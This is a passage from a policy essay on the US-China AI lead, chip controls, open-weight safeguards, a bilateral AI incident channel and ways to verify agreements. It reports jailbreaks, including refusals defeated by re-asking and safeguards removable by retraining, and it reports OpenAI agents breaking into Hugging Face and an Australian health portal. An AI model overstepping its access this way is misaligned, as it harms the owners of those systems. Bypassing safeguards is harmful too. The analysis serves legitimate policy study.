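These numbers may not yet reflect the latest American advances, because a lag can't be measured until the follower has caught up. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In CAISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of building attacks against part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

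### What chip controls could add

Export controls affect the gap by limiting rivals' access to chips. A developer with more chips can train bigger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds, because finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which also require chips.

Anthropic takes its two main figures for this advantage from other people's studies. One is a forecast that Huawei's output, measured in raw processing performance, will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It comes from an analysis of the two companies' product plans, and it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the American chips that Chinese companies already own or rent.

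The other estimate is that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. This one compares what developers in each country could use. It describes what stricter controls might achieve, not today's advantage.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what such an advantage is worth in time. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, cites research that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months as methods improve. Suppose an American developer has R times as much compute as its Chinese rival when it builds a new model. Suppose also that the rival learns the better methods as soon as anyone does, and doubles its own compute every 12 months. It can then match the American model after this many months:

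lag = log₂(R) ÷ (1/8 + 1/12)

When R is 11, the lag is about 17 months, well inside Anthropic's range. When R is 3, it is just under eight months, close to what testers measure now. The 12-month doubling is an invented figure, and developers also differ in talent and money. Still, by this formula, if smuggled and rented chips raised China's compute from an eleventh of America's to a third, they would cut the lead by more than half.

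### How the gap narrows

Some American chips reach China illegally. Anthropic cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Tom's Hardware reports that advanced Nvidia B300 chips were also recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom (*New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

Renting is harder to stop because the chips never have to enter China. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

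Days later, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

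The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them running at 40% of their top speed would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take those chips about seven months. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is more speculative, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take them about seven years.

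A data centre just under the limit would therefore be a poor place to train a frontier model, but a Chinese company could still use it for experiments or smaller models. The company could also rent from several data centres at once, since the limit applies to each one separately unless they are linked. The US government is also willing to keep selling weaker chips. On the day of the rule, Trump called these sales "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

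Distillation also helps a developer make up for missing chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories distill American companies' models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The method helps followers more than leaders because it requires a better model to copy. It still takes a fair amount of compute, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hinder it. A bill to address distillation passed a House committee unanimously, but better detection of the accounts by American companies would probably help most.

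The US government can restrict hardware sales much more easily than the spread of better methods, which can happen without anyone breaking a law. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. CNAS notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through distillation (training on the outputs of OpenAI's models) or conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

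Chinese-made chips are the slowest of these routes and could become the most important. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Critics say the controls push China to develop its own industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily before the controls began and still hasn't caught up. That is a fair account of the past few years, but CNAS, which supports the controls, warns that China could eventually build a supply chain that the US can't restrict. So even if the allied lead lasts until 2028, it might not last until 2035.

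### The unprotected period

AISI thinks of the gap as preparation time. While only the developers of closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use those models to prepare for attackers to get it too. If preparing defences takes longer than the lead lasts, the difference is the unprotected period. For example, if defences are ready 12 months after the ability first appears, a four-month lead leaves eight months without protection and an 18-month lead leaves none.

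| Time to prepare defences | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

An extra month of lead can help a lot or not at all, depending on how long defences take to prepare. If they take six months, lengthening the lead from eight months to 18 gains nothing. Speeding up the defences helps just as much as lengthening the lead and needs no chip controls.

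Some evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Hospitals and governments with old software will take much longer to protect than a browser that updates itself.

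D is harder to estimate for the other dangers. For an epidemic, it might be several years if countries have to build up disease surveillance and the capacity to make vaccines. Nobody has a defence against loss of control that is known to work, so nobody can say how long a lead would have to be. The formula also assumes that rivals develop the ability themselves. If someone steals the weights of an American model or gets past its safeguards, the lead is effectively zero.

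Allied developers would also lose some of their lead if they slowed down. Suppose they all stopped for six months before building a model with some dangerous ability, while Chinese developers carried on. An 18-month lead would shrink to 12 months, still enough time to prepare defences that take a year. An eight-month lead would shrink to two months, leaving ten months without those defences. With a four-month lead, Chinese developers would build such a model two months before the allies, and defenders wouldn't have the best model to prepare with.

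This helps explain why Amodei wants to slow down while keeping strict chip controls, which would replace some of the lead that a slowdown uses up.

How much a pause shortens the allied lead also depends on its timing. If developers hold back a model they have already built while defenders use it, they lose none of their lead in that model's abilities, though rivals get closer to the next ones. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, a pause may also shorten the lead by less than its full length, because they would have fewer new models to copy. When one company pauses alone, the allied lead needn't shrink as long as another allied company is at the frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay put its own position at risk more than the coalition's. If every allied developer had done the same, the delay would have used up about a third of a four-month lead, but only 8% of an 18-month one.

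### Open weights and safeguards

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which limits how much an allied lead can protect against criminals and terrorists. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses those options for good. Chip controls don't help much either, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

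Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but someone with $85 could try about 70 times.

Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528, when jailbroken, complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has a stake in such comparisons. According to its 2025 page on the work, Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it also exists to advance American leadership in AI. Results for newer Chinese models are more mixed.

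GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's July 2026 tests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. CAISI used different questions from those behind the 94% figure, so the results don't show exactly how much has changed. They suggest that a Chinese developer can train a model to refuse openly malicious requests when it wants to.

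Other Chinese models have improved less. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested the newer Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got around the refusals just by asking again.

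Even good refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them by retraining the model or altering its weights. CAISI tested only whether prompts could defeat the safeguards, so misuse would be at least as easy as its results suggest. Better safety training in China would do the most good for models that stay on the developer's servers. For dangerous open-weight models, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights, and Chinese developers and Beijing make that decision for Chinese models.

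Not everyone wants fewer open models. AISI points out that people can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or withdraw them, and safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, calls this overstated. He says hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

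The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models yet. The gap is odd for a coalition that worries about open weights, since American companies publish them too.

### Accidents at the leader's own laboratories

A lead over rivals does not protect anyone from an accident at the leading laboratory. The danger starts as soon as the system exists, often months before any rival has a similar one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal while the United States was ahead, and the break-ins would have been no harder if China had been two years further behind.

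A long lead could help indirectly, but only if the leader uses some of it for slower testing and stronger containment. A longer lead would also leave fewer people outside the leading laboratories with models good enough to help when something went wrong. For example, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Beijing, while OpenAI's agents were attacking it.

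## What the United States and China have done together and separately

OpenAI's agents could just as easily have broken into a Chinese company, and the Chinese government might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. The United States and China have discussed such dangers on and off since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to one American official, to keep people involved in military decisions. They have published very few details.

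### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side published its own account, and neither announced a substantive agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, describes the meeting as one for "setting up the table". That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing.

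Official talks on AI then stopped. Little cooperation followed the Lima agreement, and China wanted to narrow the American lead, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

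Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but their officials described the purpose differently. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Both governments share Bessent's narrow aim, since neither wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make weapons. Guo's description was broad enough to include Chinese complaints about access to American technology.

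Some people in China doubted that the talks were motivated by safety. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the meeting because it feared losing the AI race. If Chinese officials shared this view, they had reason to ask for something in return for talking.

### The September agreement

The new dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026 and held a first session on AI. China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

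One advantage of this arrangement is that both men are senior and their teams meet often. September's trade round was the eighth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the arrangement also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so a quarrel over trade could interrupt talks on both, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology:

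| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

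"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference in terms does no harm as long as both sides know that. The last row matters more, because the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own texts went on using "AI". So an American announcement that Xi has agreed to something does not show that Beijing considers itself bound.

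The two presidents also differed in tone. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. At the White House, Xi said their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). He also proposed that they jointly guard against its misuse. Bessent's position was closer to Xi's than to Trump's. He said later sessions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government has published an agreed agenda.

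### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and Beijing had objected. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but big disagreements over chips remained.

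The two sides' accounts of this meeting have much less in common than their accounts from September. The only sentence on AI in Global Times (2026) reports Xi's call to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, not an agreement between the two leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

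Trump claimed more at a press conference the next day, where he announced the "joint guardrails" without giving details. He justified them by saying the technology "may be too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said at the press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In an interview with the newspaper, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same.

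Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

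No official text confirms Bessent's account. VOA reported the following week that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Global Times' summary of it is about avoiding nuclear war and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Bessent, who took part in the talks, is so far the only source for the agreement, and the White House had already claimed in September that Xi had accepted a term his government then declined to adopt.

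Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

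Deciding how much humans must participate is harder. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He added that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

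The Lima agreement was much clearer about what it ruled out because it covered a single decision. The Shenzhen version would cover far more of the danger of military escalation if both governments wrote it down. They could do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the incident channel would have to work

Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent during a test and it breaks into an American water utility. Beijing can warn Washington only if the company notices and tells its government, and officials judge the incident serious enough to report. Someone in Washington then has to receive the message, understand it and believe it. So far the two governments have publicly agreed only that a channel for such warnings should exist.

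They have not said which incidents would trigger a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission, which would include a case like the Australian health portal. Chan's example, an attack that shuts down a hospital, implies a much higher threshold.

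A low reporting threshold could make important warnings hard to find among minor ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a worldwide count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Many of them concerned privacy, human rights or transparency, which have little to do with catastrophe. With a high threshold, governments would not hear about the smaller failures that might come before a large one.

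Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A hotline is more useful for accidents, because a government whose company has lost control of an agent wants its rival to know that nobody ordered the attack. A government that did order an attack will keep quiet or pretend it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either side would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

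The governments haven't said who would staff the channel either. Bessent and He lead the talks, but Triolo thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The United States could use CAISI, which already tests models. China's nearest equivalent is an association of research institutions with good foreign contacts but no clear power to make companies hand over information.

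The September texts also leave open what happens after a warning. They don't oblige the sender to shut the agent down, share its records or help repair the damage, and they don't call for the receiver to delay a response while it checks the sender's account.

### Why Triolo starts with domestic rules

Triolo points out, in discussing domestic reporting, that a government can pass on only what it knows. The Medicare breach shows how little a government may know. Australia didn't hear of the breach for 84 days, and OpenAI itself didn't know about it for the first 54. A hotline between governments would have been no use during those 54 days. In the remaining 30, Washington could have used one to send a warning only if OpenAI had told it about the breach.

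A law requiring companies to report serious incidents could have removed most of the second delay, but not the first, which resulted from a failure of monitoring. Both countries would need such a law, because a government that always sent warnings and never received any would soon question whether it benefited from the arrangement.

Reporting can also expose sensitive information. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to reveal a software flaw that nobody else knows about, or how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but only if the two sides find a way to protect such information.

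McGuire doubts that the two countries can cooperate much more than this. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side then has a reason to avoid serious limits. The United States doesn't want to lose time or give away its methods, and China doesn't want rules that would keep it behind.

Chan, by contrast, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan too considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A leader may feel secure enough to talk and still not want to bargain. McGuire was speaking before Shenzhen, and he would prove too pessimistic if Trump's guardrails became real commitments, but so far they lack the details to count as commitments.

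Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University makes a more modest proposal, that each country explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. These talks would help the two governments take parallel action without having to trust each other's promises.

### Finding common words, and the United Nations

Even that conversation needs terms that both sides understand in the same way. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared vocabulary of risk, which could matter a great deal for the incident channel. If American officials use "loss of control" for any agent that exceeds its instructions, while Chinese officials use it only for a system that nobody can stop, the Americans will expect warnings that the Chinese see no reason to send.

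Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a meeting at which unofficial experts from both countries sorted AI risks into tiers and compared what they meant by "loss of control". They worked through scenarios involving non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently, and followed up the Lima agreement by discussing AI and nuclear weapons. Unofficial experts can explore such questions more freely than diplomats, but they can't commit either government to a definition.

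The United Nations might help with definitions too. In 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance where governments can discuss that evidence. Neither can order a country or company to do anything, but a common scientific assessment could make it harder for one government to dismiss another's warning as propaganda.

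China wants the UN to have a much larger role. Guo said in September that the UN should be central to AI governance, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend a system built around it. Trump opposes global regulation of AI. The UN bodies let the two powers compare evidence, but they provide no way to resolve the disagreement over who should make rules.

### What each country requires of its own developers

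Both governments have also acted separately, through statements of principle and binding rules, which are easy to confuse. A rule is binding if someone can penalise a company for not taking a precaution it requires. The two countries' binding rules cover rather different things.

In the United States, the binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

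These laws do only part of what Triolo wants. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach of the Australian portal. A report to California's emergency office would also have to reach Washington before anyone could pass it to Beijing.

The federal government asks for more, but compliance is voluntary. It has a scheme for getting early access to models, and in September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord.

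China has binding national rules, but they mostly cover what AI produces. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on safety assessment, which can delay a product's launch. Other rules require labels on AI-made text, images and video. The generative AI rules apply only to services for the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

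China addresses the more extreme dangers in documents with less legal force. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cyberspace regulator first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and gives developers guidance. The Shanghai AI Lab's testing requirement applies only to the lab.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Main precaution | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report critical incidents | Yes |
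| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Federal testing scheme | Developers that join | Give the government access before release | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services for the Chinese public | Safety assessment | Yes |
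| China's labelling rules | Providers of AI-made content | Label the content | Yes |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Guidance on risks, including loss of control | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab's framework | The lab itself | Tests for extreme-risk abilities | Only on itself |

The table lists no binding national rule in either country that would stop a developer from releasing a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. This is the most obvious gap for both countries to fill if parallel action is to work without a treaty. U.S. states come closest to having such a rule, but they mainly require companies to disclose their plans and accidents. China has the stronger system for checking models before the public can use them, but it uses that system mostly to check content.

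### How seriously Beijing takes the danger

Whether China would use that machinery against catastrophic risks depends partly on whether its leaders think those risks are real. The best evidence comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of the body that China presents as its AI safety institute. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

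The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside the AI summit there. It links existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They say the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues believe this, though the exact relationship is unclear.

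In its first months, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself. It also placed no binding duties on Chinese developers. Some of its members do run tests, including on whether models will help people make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders can't always tell how good those tests are. Members also test for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image.

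Singer and colleagues found reasons to believe the concern is real. The association gives a platform to experts who have government connections and seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. Unlike many newer safety institutes, it concentrates on the most extreme risks. It also deals with other countries outside the UN, although Beijing usually prefers to work within the UN. A speech by Xi suggested that the association's experts might be influencing the leadership.

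Singer and colleagues also found reasons for doubt. The Party may have backed CnAISDA largely to gain a seat in international discussions, and its immediate priority was using AI for economic growth. One member institution has little connection with AI and may be there to represent industry. They suggested watching whether concrete commitments followed a big AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. That month, China produced a global action plan and a proposal for a new international organisation, both aimed mainly at other countries. The study is now more than a year old, and Beijing has since updated its safety guidance, but the guidance is still not binding.

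Chinese writing on AI safety also tends to criticise American policy. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 report, whose contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European academics, treats loss of control as a real danger and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. People can worry about losing control of AI and also dislike export controls, though a sceptic could see the safety language as a way to get the controls lifted. Amodei's warnings likewise come with policy demands that suit his company.

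Xi may also be sincere about "human control" but not mean exactly what Western researchers mean by it. His government checks chatbots for political content, so it has its own reasons to fear AI that behaves unexpectedly. The motive hardly matters for preventing accidents if the result is careful testing and containment. It matters more for misuse, because a state can keep an AI system firmly under control and still use it to spy on a rival.

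Beijing's record is hardest to defend in light of its content rules, which show that the government can make companies assess a model before launch when it cares enough about what the model might do. It has not yet required such assessments for biological weapons or loss of control. Washington is open to similar criticism, since it made Anthropic switch off two models overnight in June but still leaves safety testing voluntary.

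## How agreements between rivals could be verified

The United States and China could promise each other to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. A common objection to such agreements is that a rival would cheat, leaving the honest state slower and no safer. Supporters reply that good verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, as Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues.

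Imperfect verification tools can still deter cheating. In the two-state game where racing was always the better choice, cheating gained a state 28 points. If a single method catches 30% of violations, the penalty has to be above 93 points to deter cheating. With six independent methods that each catch 30%, at least one catches a violation 88% of the time, and a penalty of 32 is enough. These numbers are invented, and the benefit of adding methods shrinks if one trick can fool several at once. The most likely penalty is that the other side starts racing again, which only works if that side discovers the cheating in time to catch up.

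### Four commitments, from easy to hard

A promise to warn a rival of AI incidents needs the least checking, because a government gains so little by breaking it. Keeping quiet avoids embarrassment and hides a software flaw, but it doesn't produce a better model. The victim may also notice the incident without a warning, as Hugging Face did. Still, Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that after a major incident Beijing might withhold information, as it did with COVID-19.

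A government that doesn't know what its companies' models have done can also appear to be cheating, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is well equipped to find out. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of just $15 million a year, while China splits the work among several ministries and regulators.

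Exchanging test methods needs little checking either. A state could study its rival's tests and hold back its own best ones, but each side can see what it receives and stop if the exchange becomes one-sided. The greater danger is that a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain knowledge about making one.

Common release standards would require developers to withhold any model that failed agreed tests. A developer that cheated could get a profitable model to market some months early, but a rival could open an account and test the released model, or download it if the weights were public. Such testing would not catch a developer that gave foreigners a safer version than its customers at home, or one that used a dangerous model internally without releasing it. A good score also means little if the developer tested a different model, and Scher and Thiergart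 (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the authenticity of test results as a separate problem.

Limits on training or deployment are the hardest to check. Governments might agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute, or not to let AI systems do AI research unsupervised. A state that secretly broke a training limit could get a generation ahead of a rival that complied. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and finding that out risks exposing a company's most valuable secrets.

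| Commitment | What a cheat gains | What a rival can observe | What checking exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Less embarrassment, a secret flaw | Attacks that reach its own networks | Software flaws, unreleased abilities |
| Exchanging test methods | The other side's ideas | What it receives, not what the other side keeps | Some knowledge about weapons and hacking |
| Common release standards | Some months of sales | Released models, but not internal use | Little for public models, more for unreleased ones |
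| Limits on training or deployment | Possibly a generation's lead | Large sites and their power use | Training methods, data and security, unless the tools hide them |

### What rivals can safely share

Even honest cooperation on safety could make a rival stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in four areas of research would speed up AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

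Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and shared protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification research is mostly about confirming existing claims, such as how much compute a training run used, so it needn't improve anyone's models. A partner could still sabotage a verification device so that it always reported compliance, so they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mainly record what both sides already know.

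Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. A computing cluster for safety research could also train dangerous models. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model's performance in other uses. For example, telling models to think step by step raised their scores on many tasks. Joint testing for biased answers is safer than joint testing for hacking skills.

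Bucknall and colleagues compare risks and don't estimate how much joint work would help. But they give an encouraging example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

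### How inspectors would check a training limit

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, checking a training limit involves finding out whether the declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and whether anyone is doing large-scale AI work somewhere else.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could track new chips because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data centre and check later that it was still there. They would also need access to China's chip factories.

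Chips that companies already own are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. It located the data centres housing just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Sales records and government declarations would account for many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would still be missing.

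The search for undeclared sites would rely partly on satellites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and needs cooling towers or big chillers that look odd next to a fairly small building. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a hundred-chip site.

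At declared sites, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Suppose a company claims it spent March running chatbots for customers. Power meters show roughly how much computing the site did. A small cluster of computers, which both sides have examined and locked, then repeats a random sample of the declared jobs and checks that the results match. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of the computing, the company has to explain the rest. The cluster could report only whether the claim was true, so inspectors would never see the model.

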